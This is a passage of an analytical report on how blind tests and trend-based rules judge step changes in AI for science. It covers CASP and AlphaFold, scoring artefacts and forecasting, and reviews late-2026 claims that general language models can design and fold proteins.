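| Test | Protection against leaked labels | Protection against repeated tries | What can still distort the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CASP | Structures unpublished, with some lapses | Five predictions, first choice marked, no feedback | Few independent proteins in some categories |
| Replicability challenge | Outcomes withheld until the round ends | No outcomes during the round, but results reported for each team's best model | Small rounds |
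| OpenADMET | Organisers hold the measurements | Final score on held-out molecules | Similar molecules in training data; entrants' private data |
| SciPredict | Papers newer than the cutoff of older models only | None, since the answers are public | Recall in newer models |
| The Singularity Gate | Findings newer than every tested model's cutoff | None once the findings are public | Choice of findings; graders' judgement |

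All of these test designs still include near-duplicates of known cases. In CASP16, all the leading groups on drug molecules worked partly from similar structures in the archive. That is fair, since a chemist would do the same, but it makes a high score weak evidence that a method would work on a protein nobody has studied.

The cases are not a random sample of the field either. CASP's targets are structures that laboratories chose to study and managed to solve. The drug companies' CASP16 data came from projects on proteins they already knew well. SciPredict contains only experiments that led to a paper.

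Entrants also differ in the data, time and human expertise they use, so a win doesn't necessarily show that a team's software would do as well alone. In the ExpansionRx contest, the second-placed team, from the drug company Merck, used the company's own data, according to Collaborative Drug Discovery's *Applying Real-World Drug Discovery Experience in the OpenADMET ExpansionRx Blind Challenge* (2026). In RNA-Puzzles, a contest on RNA structures, automated servers have 48 hours and human experts have three to four weeks. Miao (2026), in *RNA Puzzles*, notes that the ranking is hard to interpret because both appear on the same scoreboard, and proposes labelling the classes separately.

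### Can blind tests keep up?

Developers release new models every few months, but CASP runs every two years. For example, a suitable version of AlphaFold 3 came too late for CASP16, so its score there was not blind. Blind tests also need funding. According to a report in STAT that boboviz (2025) quoted on a forum, Google DeepMind agreed to a one-time gift that would support CASP for about 12 months. That makes a developer of the leading methods one of the contest's funders, although the assessors remain independent.

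One response is to release new data continuously. OpenADMET launched its PXR challenge on April 1, 2026, six days after it published its lessons from the previous one. Organisers can also run every older model on each new batch, so that all models are tested on the same items. But the batches are small. If two methods give different results on 20% of molecules and their true scores differ by four points, it takes about 480 molecules for the gap to exceed the 95% margin. At 50 new molecules a month, collecting that many would take nearly ten months, and both methods may be out of date by then.

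Another option is for a third party to keep private data and test each model when it comes out, as Dyno did with its unpublished RNA sequences. This takes days instead of years. But outsiders can't check the labels or look for near-duplicates, and the data become less useful for testing as the holder returns more scores. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer also receives the inputs and could run its own measurements on them before the next test.

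Developers can also register predictions in advance for experiments already under way in other people's laboratories. They deposit a file with a prediction for each experiment in a registry that records the date. To keep the predictions secret until the results arrive, they can deposit only a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. They can start selling the model the same day, and the laboratories do no extra work.

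Registration proves when a prediction was made, but not how many others the developer made. A developer could therefore register ten different sets of predictions and later reveal only the best. To prevent this, the registry has to show every file a developer deposits, and each file should state in advance which experiments count, how the developer will score the predictions and which simple method will serve as a baseline.

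## What counts as a step change, and how can one be forecast?

A gain that holds up in a blind test is real, but it may be no larger than expected from the earlier trend. To call it a step change, a judge needs earlier scores on the same measure and a rule for extrapolating from them.

### Years of progress at the previous rate

The research group AI Impacts needed such a rule when it searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. As AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains, the researchers estimate how fast a measure had been improving before each new record. They work out how many years that rate would have taken to produce the same gain, then subtract the years that actually passed:

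$$D = \frac{y_{\text{new}} - y_{\text{last}}}{r} - (t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{last}})$$

Here *y* is the record, *t* its date and *r* the previous rate of progress per year. If the last record was 600 units five years ago and the trend was two units a year, a new record of 800 represents 100 years of progress at the previous rate. The gain took five years, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of at least ten years substantial and one of at least 100 years large.

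Because *D* subtracts the elapsed time, catching up does not count. If a field stands still for a century and then makes the expected century of progress at once, *D* is zero. The rate *r* is the average between the first and last points of the trend, and the researchers judge where a trend begins. They also judge whether each jump is "robust". Only a clear departure from an established trend qualifies, because a new record that misses a sparse or scattered trend is not very surprising.

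### AlphaFold at CASP13 and CASP14

CASP's main score for single proteins is GDT_TS. Assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one, find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions, and average the four percentages (*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre. Random models score about 20. As a rule of thumb, a score of 70 means the overall shape is right, and a score above 95 matches the accuracy of experiments (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021, *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*).

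The hardest targets, called free-modelling targets, have no detectable relative among known structures. Bouatta and colleagues give the best median scores on these targets for three rounds. *Combining cysteine scanning with chemical labeling to map protein-protein interactions* gives an earlier score of about 35 in 2006, but does not name the target category.

| Round | Year | Best median score on the hardest targets |
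|---|---|---|
| CASP7 | 2006 | about 35 |
| CASP12 | 2016 | about 40 |
| CASP13 (first AlphaFold) | 2018 | 58.9 |
| CASP14 (AlphaFold 2) | 2020 | 87 |

From 2006 to 2016 the score rose by half a point a year. The first AlphaFold added 18.9 points in two years. At the earlier rate that would have taken 38 years, so the jump was 36 years. For 2020, the size of the jump depends on which trend is used. AI Impacts does not assume a faster trend after a single jump, so its rule would use the average from 2006 to 2018, which is two points a year. AlphaFold 2's gain of 28.1 points then equals 14 years of progress in two years, a jump of 12 years.

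| Trend used for CASP14 | Points per year | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2016 | 0.5 | 54 years |
| 2006 to 2018 | 2.0 | 12 years |
| 2016 to 2018 | 9.5 | 1 year |

Someone who thought in 2018 that progress had sped up would therefore have seen AlphaFold 2 arrive only a year earlier than expected. There was some reason to think so in 2018. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2019) describes "dramatic progress" at CASP13 in modelling without known structures as templates, and several groups besides DeepMind entered strong deep-learning systems in that round. The 2006 figure is also rough, and if the true value was 30, the jumps shrink to 17 years and just under 10. The safest description is that progress from 2016 to 2020 was clearly faster than in the decade before.

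Easier targets cannot explain AlphaFold 2's lead, because every group in a round predicts the same proteins. CASP ranks groups by Z-scores, which measure how far a prediction is above the average for its target. *Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* reports that AlphaFold 2's total was two to three times that of the next groups, though the others had also improved greatly. AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on only five of about 100 targets. Three of these were parts of larger complexes, and biologists had determined the structures of the other two by nuclear magnetic resonance, which may be less accurate than X-ray crystallography.

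### What happened after the contest

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code in July 2021 and opened a public database of predicted structures, which held more than 200 million by 2022. Biologists could then run the method on proteins whose structures they had measured themselves, and CASP could test it again without DeepMind's involvement, as it did in 2024 with the ColabFold server.

Crystallographers provided a different kind of check. An X-ray experiment records the brightness of each diffracted beam but not its phase, and the structure cannot be calculated without the phases. Researchers often borrow starting phases from the known structure of a related protein, a technique called molecular replacement. When no related structure is known, a sufficiently accurate prediction can take its place. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure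 Prediction (CASP)*, report that models from CASP14 had already helped to solve difficult crystal structures. This is strong evidence that those models were accurate, because a wrong model would not have fitted the X-ray data.

AlphaFold 2 achieved less than the phrase "solved protein folding" suggests. Bouatta and colleagues point out that it predicts a protein's final structure without explaining how the chain folds into it, and they compare it to a powerful new experimental technique. They also think it is best understood as predicting the shape a protein takes under crystallisation conditions. It remained weak on the effects of mutations and on proteins that switch between shapes, as the tests of recall showed.

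The fast progress also did not continue on the same measure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only a small improvement from 2020 to 2022, after which the scores levelled off near the noise ceiling. Scores that close to the ceiling cannot show a step change, however much the methods improve.

### A jump or a steeper slope

After a jump, a measure returns to its old rate of improvement from a higher level. If the slope has changed, the gap between the measure and the old trend keeps growing. The two patterns can look the same for the first few data points, but they lead to very different forecasts.

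OpenAI's published log-perplexity figures for 13 of its models show a recent example of a steeper slope. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it was not trained on, here a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast. Nine months at the new rate lowers it by 0.117, which would have taken 5.3 years at the old rate. Even if one model had made all of that progress, it would have been 4.6 years ahead of the old trend, well short of ten years. But the improvement began with GPT-5.3 and continued through GPT-6.2, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

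Whether the new slope will last depends on its cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, and that the delayed research and computing power then took effect together. In that case the slope should flatten again once that backlog is used up. AI Impacts' rule against counting catch-up would not settle the question, because the trend is measured from 2022 and the supposed delay covers much of that period. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the sample of code is small.

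Checking several measures helps, because they can give different results. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI compared a single straight trend with trends that change level or slope, on four measures of AI ability. Three showed an acceleration at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, based on a test that allows only five attempts at writing code and no outside tools, fitted a single straight line. Log-perplexity can miss gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Kaplan (2026) notes that log-perplexity does not depend on this stage in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes the equivalent curve for Anthropic.

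### How a metric can create a false step

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many apparently sudden gains come from all-or-nothing scoring. Other researchers had reported abilities that seemed absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. More than 92% of the reported cases on BIG-Bench, a large set of language tasks, used one of two metrics that give no partial credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers by how close they were to the correct digits, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also produced false jumps in image-recognition networks by using all-or-nothing metrics.

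The same thing can happen with a prediction of how a drug binds to a protein. Suppose the drug touches the protein at ten contacts, a contest counts a prediction as correct only if all ten are right, and errors at the contacts are independent. If each year's model is ten percentage points more accurate at each contact than the previous year's, the scores are as follows.

| Year | Each contact right | All ten right |
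|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |

The middle column is a straight line, but the last column gains 24 points in year 5 after averaging 3.5 a year. By AI Impacts' formula, that is nearly seven years of progress in one, a jump of almost six years that comes only from the way the results are scored. The jump disappears if the forecaster treats the earlier growth as exponential, because the score had been multiplying by almost five each year and only tripled in year 5. AI Impacts does lean towards exponential trends when a curve bends upwards. Small tests exaggerate the effect. On 100 drugs, the model from year 2 would score exactly zero more than half the time, so it would seem to have no ability at all.

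CASP's jump did not come from this kind of scoring. GDT_TS credits each amino acid separately at four distance cutoffs, so it rises fairly steadily when accuracy improves steadily.

Critics of Schaeffer and colleagues have replied that the harsh metric is sometimes the one that matters. Jason Wei, who led the original work on sudden abilities, argued in a 2023 blog post that a sum with one wrong digit should count as wrong. Du, Zeng and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks models did no better than guessing until their log-perplexity fell below a threshold, even when scored with smooth metrics.

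In scientific prediction, smooth gains in accuracy can produce a real step in usefulness. Molecular replacement either works or fails, so a smooth improvement in predicted structures can make many crystal structures solvable within a few years. A forecaster who followed only the number of solved crystals would not have foreseen this step. The smooth accuracy score is better for forecasting, and the threshold at which molecular replacement starts to work shows when the predictions become useful.

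### Writing a question that can be resolved

A usable forecasting question specifies the test, the threshold, the date and who will score it. "Will AI transform drug discovery?" specifies none of these, so two forecasters could disagree about the answer.

The definition of a step change can supply the threshold for a forecasting question. Suppose that the solubility contest runs every year on fresh molecules and that the last three winners got 58%, 59.5% and 61% of predictions within 0.5 logarithmic units, a trend of 1.5 points a year. To be ten years ahead of that trend, the next winner would need 11 years of progress, or 16.5 points, which means a score of 77.5%. The question could read: "Will the best entry in the 2027 round predict the solubility of at least 77.5% of 1,000 newly measured molecules to within 0.5 logarithmic units, with one submission per team, according to results that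 the organiser publishes by 31 March 2028?"

The question should also say that it is void if the organiser cancels the round, and that the corrected ranking counts if someone finds leaked labels before the closing date. It should refer to the organiser's measurement, not a developer's announcement, since developers choose what to announce. The forecaster also has to check that the threshold is within reach. The noise ceiling in this example was 84%, so once winners reach 68%, no entry could make a ten-year jump, and the organiser would need more accurate labels or a harder test.

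### Choosing a reference class

The starting probability, or prior, should come from earlier claims of the same kind. A forecaster might take all announcements, at least two years old, of a record gain on a hidden-label task in chemistry or biology, and count how many turned out to be step changes. The forecaster should decide which claims qualify before looking up any outcomes. Otherwise the list will include AlphaFold but may leave out the models that predicted the effects of gene perturbations less accurately than simple addition.

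AI Impacts' collection of historical jumps is a poor source for a prior. One version of its tally counted 68 jumps of more than ten years in 17 technological trends, but the researchers had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. AI Impacts (2015) therefore offers the results only as "a loose upper bound" on how often such jumps happen in similar trends.

A narrow reference class resembles the new claim more closely but contains fewer cases. If a forecaster finds 40 comparable announcements, two of which were step changes, the prior is 5%. But with so few cases, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 1.4% to 16.5%.

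### Updating on evidence

Evidence changes the probability according to how much more often it appears when the claim is true than when it is false. In terms of odds,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{step change})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no step change})}$$

In this example, which uses invented rates, 90% of real step changes come with a large headline gain on some benchmark, and so do 30% of other claims, because of leakage, selection or a weak baseline. Among 1,000 claims with a prior of 5%, 50 are real and 950 are not. Headline gains accompany 45 of the real ones and 285 of the others. A claim with a headline gain is therefore a step change in 45 out of 330 cases, or about 14%.

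Next, the method enters a blind test. Assume that 80% of the real step changes pass and 5% of the others do. That leaves 36 real ones and about 14 others, so if the method passes, the probability that it is a real step change rises to 72%. If it fails, the probability drops to about 3%.

The headline gain multiplies the odds by only 3, while success in the blind test multiplies them by 16, almost entirely because only 5% of methods that are not step changes pass. That rate varies a good deal between blind tests. If a test is full of near-duplicates of known molecules, 20% of such methods might pass.

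| Assumptions | After the headline gain | After success in a blind test |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 14% | 72% |
| Headline gain in 60% of other claims | 7% | 56% |
| Blind success in 20% of other claims | 14% | 39% |
| Prior of 1.4% | 4% | 40% |
| Prior of 16.5% | 37% | 90% |

A forecaster should therefore state the rates with the answer, so that others can replace the ones they disagree with. The 5% also has to be the pass rate among false claims that already had a headline gain. These may pass more often than other false claims if the same leaked data help in both tests. A second public benchmark that shares its molecules with the first adds almost no evidence.

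### How published forecasts have fared

Most published forecasts about AI concern general ability, and few concern predicting laboratory results. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP that regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and members of the public about AI progress. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared forecasts with outcomes a little over a year later. The table draws on Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of programming problems.

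| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 40% at the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
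| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI appeared to solve one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. The wording of a forecasting question also matters, because a question about a validated proof could resolve years later than one about its announcement.

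Forecasters predicted AI's wider effects more accurately than its scores. High scores came sooner than they predicted. People often expect high scores to bring large changes in economic output or employment, but most forecasters expected no such change by now, and none has appeared.

Todd gives two reasons for the misses. First, in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so the forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Forecasters of CASP14 faced the same choice. The score in 2018 was 58.9. Extending the trend since 2006 gave about 63 for 2020, and extending the trend since 2016 gave about 78. A forecast halfway between them would have been about 70, but AlphaFold 2 scored 87. Second, Todd had thought in percentage points, but when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a gain as going from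 10% to 20%. A forecaster who makes either error will mistake ordinary progress on the new trend for a series of step changes.

One panellist selected these results from a period in which AI progress sped up, so they do not show that forecasts are always too low. Raising estimates to compensate would be a mistake in a field like single-protein prediction, where the score has reached its ceiling.

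AI systems can now make such forecasts themselves. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, both on the ForecastBench test and in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. General-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems. It is still unclear how well any of them do on conditional questions, such as "If this method succeeds in next year's blind test, will independent laboratories adopt it within two years?" These forecasts can be checked only when the condition is met.

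Rare events make a track record hard to establish. If 5% of claims are step changes, a forecaster who gives every claim 5% gets an average Brier score of 0.0475, and one who gives every claim 1% gets 0.0491. The second forecaster's estimate is only a fifth of the true rate, but it would take about 460 resolved questions for the difference between their scores to exceed the 95% margin of error.

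## Do the protein results of late 2026 show a step change?

In late November 2026, OpenAI and several independent researchers reported that general-purpose language models could do work that biologists normally give to specialist protein models. Some commentators declared the specialist models obsolete. The reports cover designing new proteins, predicting the next amino acid in a sequence, and predicting a protein's shape. A general model could match the specialist models at one of these tasks and fail at another, so each result needs its own checks.

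### OpenAI's designs

The strongest claim comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026 with a preprint subtitled "Beyond Specialized Models". OpenAI says that its GPT-6 models can design protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and code, and that an internal research model "matched or outperformed specialized models on many protein design tasks" (quoted in らぼまる, *OpenAI、GPT-6が専用モデルなしでタンパク質構造と配列を設計できると発表*, 2026).

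In the first laboratory experiment, the models designed minibinders, which are small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) describes the division of work:

1. GPT-6.2 started from the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to fit them.
2. Specialist models supplied amino-acid sequences for these shapes.
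3. Specialist models also filtered the candidates.
4. Onava, a protein company working with OpenAI, tested 322 of them in the laboratory.

Of the 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target, with at least one success for each of the five targets. The claim to work without specialist models holds only for the first step, in which GPT-6.2 produced the shapes. Other specialist programs still handled the later steps. This division of work is normal in the field. RFdiffusion, a leading specialist model from 2023, also produces only shapes, and its users rely on other programs for the sequences and the filtering.

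RFdiffusion's original paper reported a success rate of 19%. If the 322 designs count as independent, the 95% interval for OpenAI's true rate runs from about 8% to 15%, which excludes 19%. But the two studies' targets only partly overlap, and some targets are much easier than others. oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists the successes by target: 18 for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. If Onava tested equal numbers for each target, the rates would range from 28% down to less than 2%, so the choice of targets could move the average by more than the gap between the two models. OpenAI accepts that its rate is lower, but points out that such rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter candidates and what they count as binding. Differences in either factor could favour either model.

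The result passes the most important check for leakage, because nobody knew whether these designs would bind until Onava tested them. A language model may still have learned from published descriptions of proteins that bind PD-L1 and VEGF-A, which are among the most studied drug targets. Comparing each successful design with all published binders would test for this. The result also lacks a fair baseline, since the 19% comes from a different laboratory and year. Binding is only the first requirement for a drug, before specificity, stability and safety.

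OpenAI's second experiment tested the sequence step. The models rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound (70%). Of 272 fragments based on five therapeutic antibodies, 179 still bound (66%). These rates are much higher because the models started from proteins that already worked. In three other sets of redesigned binders, the new sequences differed from the originals by a median of 50%, 43% and 15%. A design that keeps 85% of a working protein starts with a large advantage, so the natural baseline is a program that changes the same number of amino acids by a simple rule.

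OpenAI also ran 14 kinds of task on computers alone. The table gives four of the results.

| Task | OpenAI's result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed fragment (MotifBench) | 43.7% (internal model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a specified fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Placing a small molecule on a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |
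| Ranking mutations by their effect on stability | 0.57 (GPT-6.2) | 0.41 (GPT-5.6) |

The first result comes from a model that outsiders can't use, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on the same benchmark. The lead on specified folds is under two points, which may be chance, depending on the number of designs. The last comparison is with OpenAI's own older model, so it doesn't show how the new one compares with specialist models. The most impressive figure, 93% for small molecules, comes from the kind of task where near-duplicates and recall can inflate scores the most. According to oaoage, OpenAI warns that memorisation may have affected some of the benchmarks and that its models remain behind specialist models at predicting complete structures.

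A computer benchmark for design also uses software to judge whether a protein would fold as intended, and the software can be wrong. OpenAI wrote in 2025, in *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences*, that such tests are "often of limited value", because better scores may not mean more useful proteins. This caveat applies to OpenAI's own MotifBench result. 凤凰网科技 notes that the preprint emphasizes MotifBench and control through ordinary language, where GPT-6 models do well, while their laboratory success rate is below RFdiffusion's. Language control is still an advantage, because a user can ask for a given number of helices, or for a particular amino acid to be buried on binding. OpenAI reports that the models follow such requests almost perfectly.

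### How much the tools explain

Anthropic reported higher success rates than OpenAI, but its models had specialist help at every step. In *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026), Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 designed binders for 15 targets and succeeded against 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs bound. Wilke (2026), in *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?*, quotes a count of 354 out of 1,320 designs (27%) from Adaptyv Bio, the company that tested them.

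Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, argues that the credit belongs mostly to the tools. Claude ran RFdiffusion3, ProteinMPNN (which chooses sequences) and several other specialist programs. Anthropic also gave it a prompt of about 30,000 tokens that explained which tools to use, how they fail and which scores to trust. Horsman thinks only a couple of thousand people could have written it. The run used 12,500 hours of high-end GPU time, and Horsman estimates that the laboratory tests cost more than $100,000. In Horsman's view, Claude has learned to run a workflow that good laboratories already had, which matters mainly because people without that expertise can now use it.

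Anthropic's own account, *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026), also attributes the result to "expert-level orchestration" of open-source models, and says that Claude could spend up to $10,000 on computing per target. The August result is therefore good evidence that a general model can manage specialized models, but no evidence that it rivals them. Measuring what Claude added would require having a fixed script or a human expert run the same programs on the same targets with the same budget. Adaptyv's earlier contests provide a rough human comparison, but they used different targets.

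In October, an internal Claude model designed minibinders against scorpion neurotoxins. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) reports that the model worked from one prompt and four follow-ups, developed with an investment research firm, and that Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience tested 211 designs. Testing by outside laboratories protects against leaked labels, as it did for OpenAI, but the success rate again needs to be compared with what the tools achieve without the model.

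Horsman's argument is weaker against OpenAI's result, because GPT-6.2 drew the shapes itself. GPT-6.2's lower success rate suggests that drawing them without specialist software still gives worse results, though the targets and laboratories were different.

### Tu's test of sequence knowledge

If a general model has its own knowledge of proteins, researchers should be able to detect it without giving the model tools. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, looked for this knowledge in proteins that almost nobody writes about. Famous proteins don't work for this test because papers print their sequences and most leading models can recite them.

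Tu tested models on 668 proteins from bacteria and archaea. The proteins came from 167 families of unknown function in Pfam, a database of protein families, and no family had a solved structure or more than three papers about it. At each of five points in a sequence, Tu gave the model everything before that point and asked for the next ten amino acids, but scored only the first. The models ran at their lowest reasoning setting. Tu then repeated the test on shuffled copies of the same proteins. Shuffling keeps the amino acids but destroys their order, so a model's best strategy on a shuffled copy is to guess common amino acids.

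Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on real proteins and 9% on shuffled ones. The table gives this difference, averaged over families.

| Model | Type | Real minus shuffled, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | General | 45.1 |
| ProGen3-3B | Protein only | 32.5 |
| ProtGPT3-10B | Protein only | 27.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | General | 27.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | General | 14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | General | 8.9 |
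| Claude Opus 4.6 | General | 0.9 |
| Five GPT models | General | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| Two Gemini models | General | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Seven open-weight models | General | 0.0 to 1.9 |

The protein-only models in the table learn from sequences alone and process them from left to right, as general models do. Other protein models, such as ESM-2, normally use the sequence on both sides of a gap. ESM-2 scored 7.0 with only the left side and 34.6 with both, which is still lower than Fable 5.2's score with one side.

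The GPT and Gemini models still scored near zero when Tu let those that allow it continue the raw text of a sequence file, so misunderstanding the question is unlikely to explain their low scores. Tu also added 90 smaller families and found that the latest Claude models did better on larger families, as protein language models do. This is expected if they learned from the sequences themselves. Written descriptions can't explain the pattern, because it holds in families with no papers.

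This result passes several checks that the design results do not. The shuffled copies are a good control, the specialists received the same input, and Tu averaged over families so that a few large ones would not dominate. The main weakness is that the 668 proteins were already in public databases. Tu excluded proteins with a relative that shares 90% or more of their amino acids, but a relative that shares 80% could remain, and a model that copied the next amino acid from it would usually be right.

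To deal with this, Tu and Leo Tianlai Chen added 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026 and had no earlier relative at 50% or more. The latest Claude models could still predict them, so exact recall cannot be the whole explanation. The test relies on the models' training cutoff being accurate, because August is after that cutoff but before Fable 5.2's release in November. The 56 proteins are enough to distinguish a score like 54% from one like 9%, but too few to rank models with similar scores.

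### Leakage or learning?

Fable 5.2 probably trained on large sequence databases such as UniProt, the main public collection. Whether that counts as leakage depends on the claim. If the claim is that a general model can now model protein sequences as well as specialist models, training on these databases is legitimate. A biologist with a newly sequenced protein has all of UniProt available, and the specialist models trained on such databases too, so withholding them from the general model would be unfair.

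It becomes leakage when the database contains the test items and the claim is about new proteins. Redesign tasks can have this problem if the score rewards a model for recovering the natural sequence of a known protein. Testing on proteins that became public later, as with the 56, avoids it.

Sequence training also affects how to explain a result. If a model has absorbed millions of sequences, its use of them is a serious alternative to the claim that it works out protein behaviour from physics and chemistry. The two companies' models differ here. GPT-6.2 scored near zero on Tu's test, so stored sequences of obscure proteins are unlikely to have helped it design binders, which fits OpenAI's account that it used reasoning and code. The score doesn't rule out recall of well-known proteins, and Tu did not test the internal model behind OpenAI's best computer results.

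Tu's series also shows why catching up should not count as a step change. The Claude models rose from about 1 point to 45 within a few releases, a large jump for general models, but a specialist model had already scored 32.5. Only the last 12.6 points are new to the field, and they are a lead over open models only. Some of that lead may come from more computing power or a newer copy of the databases.

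### Folding without specialist networks

Predicting a protein's shape is a harder test of understanding than predicting the next letter in its sequence. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026), which a team at Google published on 3 December, gave 12 coding agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic the protein sequences from CASP16, the 2024 contest. The agents had to predict the position of every atom within a fixed time. They could write and run programs but could not use other neural networks, such as AlphaFold. They could search databases of sequences and structures in the open-book setting but not in the closed-book setting.

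The best agent, Fable 5.2, reached a mean GDT_TS of 56.9 with the databases and 24.1 without. GDT_TS, CASP's main score for single proteins, averages the percentages of amino acids placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. A prediction for a protein of 100 amino acids would score 57 if it placed 20 within 1 ångström, 45 within 2, 71 within 4 and 92 within 8. It would have roughly the right shape, with most details wrong. A prediction with 57 amino acids placed exactly and the other 43 more than 8 ångströms away would also score 57. The score without databases is easier to interpret, because random models score about 20. Without databases, even the best agent was barely folding proteins, and the databases account for almost nine tenths of its advantage over a random model.

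The open-book average combines two very different results. The agents came near AlphaFold 3's accuracy when the structure database contained a close relative of the target, but their mean score was less than half of AlphaFold 3's when the search found no match. In the first case, an agent can do well by copying the relative's shape and adjusting it, and biologists have had programs that do this for decades. One of those programs, given the same databases, would therefore be a better baseline than AlphaFold 3 for judging whether the agents add anything.

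This test was not blind. The contest ended in 2024 and laboratories have since published structures from it, so they could be in the agents' training data or in the databases. Judging by the scores, access to these structures seems to have helped little. An agent that found a target's own structure would score close to 100, and any target for which the search found nothing cannot have had its structure in the database. Recall from training should have raised the closed-book score well above 24. AlphaFold 3 is at a disadvantage here because its training data are older, yet it still won easily on the targets without relatives.

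The agents were also bad at judging their own work. Zheng's team tested whether two traditional tools could pick the better of two attempts by the same agent. The tools were Rosetta, a long-established protein modelling program, and a force field, a formula for the energy of an arrangement of atoms. Both did barely better than chance. Current specialist systems are good at choosing among candidates. EnsembleFold's success at CASP17 depended on this, and Mao and Yang report that its team also ranked first at estimating the accuracy of models.

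*Dream-Folding-Bench* concludes in its abstract that people have "totally underestimated" coding agents. Writing a program that gets a protein's shape roughly right within a time limit is remarkable for a general model. But the program depends on a related protein whose structure is already known, so the result is weak evidence that general models rival specialist ones.

### The argument from recall

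On 6 December, Ouyang rejected the more enthusiastic reading in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*. Ouyang argues that recent models were trained on large amounts of biological data and may have memorised some of it. Ouyang also describes an earlier experiment that tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could fold proteins the way a human expert would. The controls included checking the model's written reasoning for signs that it had recognised the protein.

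Written reasoning can reveal recall but can't rule it out, because a model may use a stored pattern without mentioning it. The experiment also tested Mythos 5.1, which is now a few models old. Fable 5.1, from the same generation, scored only a third as high as Fable 5.2 on Tu's test, so a conclusion about how Mythos 5.1 folds proteins may not hold for its successors.

Ouyang also mentions that leading general models beat the best automated methods from early CASP rounds on a third-party benchmark that recreates the conditions of those rounds. This is the weakest of the results as evidence of a step change. The answers have been public for many years, so any model could have trained on them, even if the benchmark follows the original rules. Specialists also overtook those automated methods long ago. If recall did not contribute, the benchmark shows at most that general models have now overtaken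 them too.

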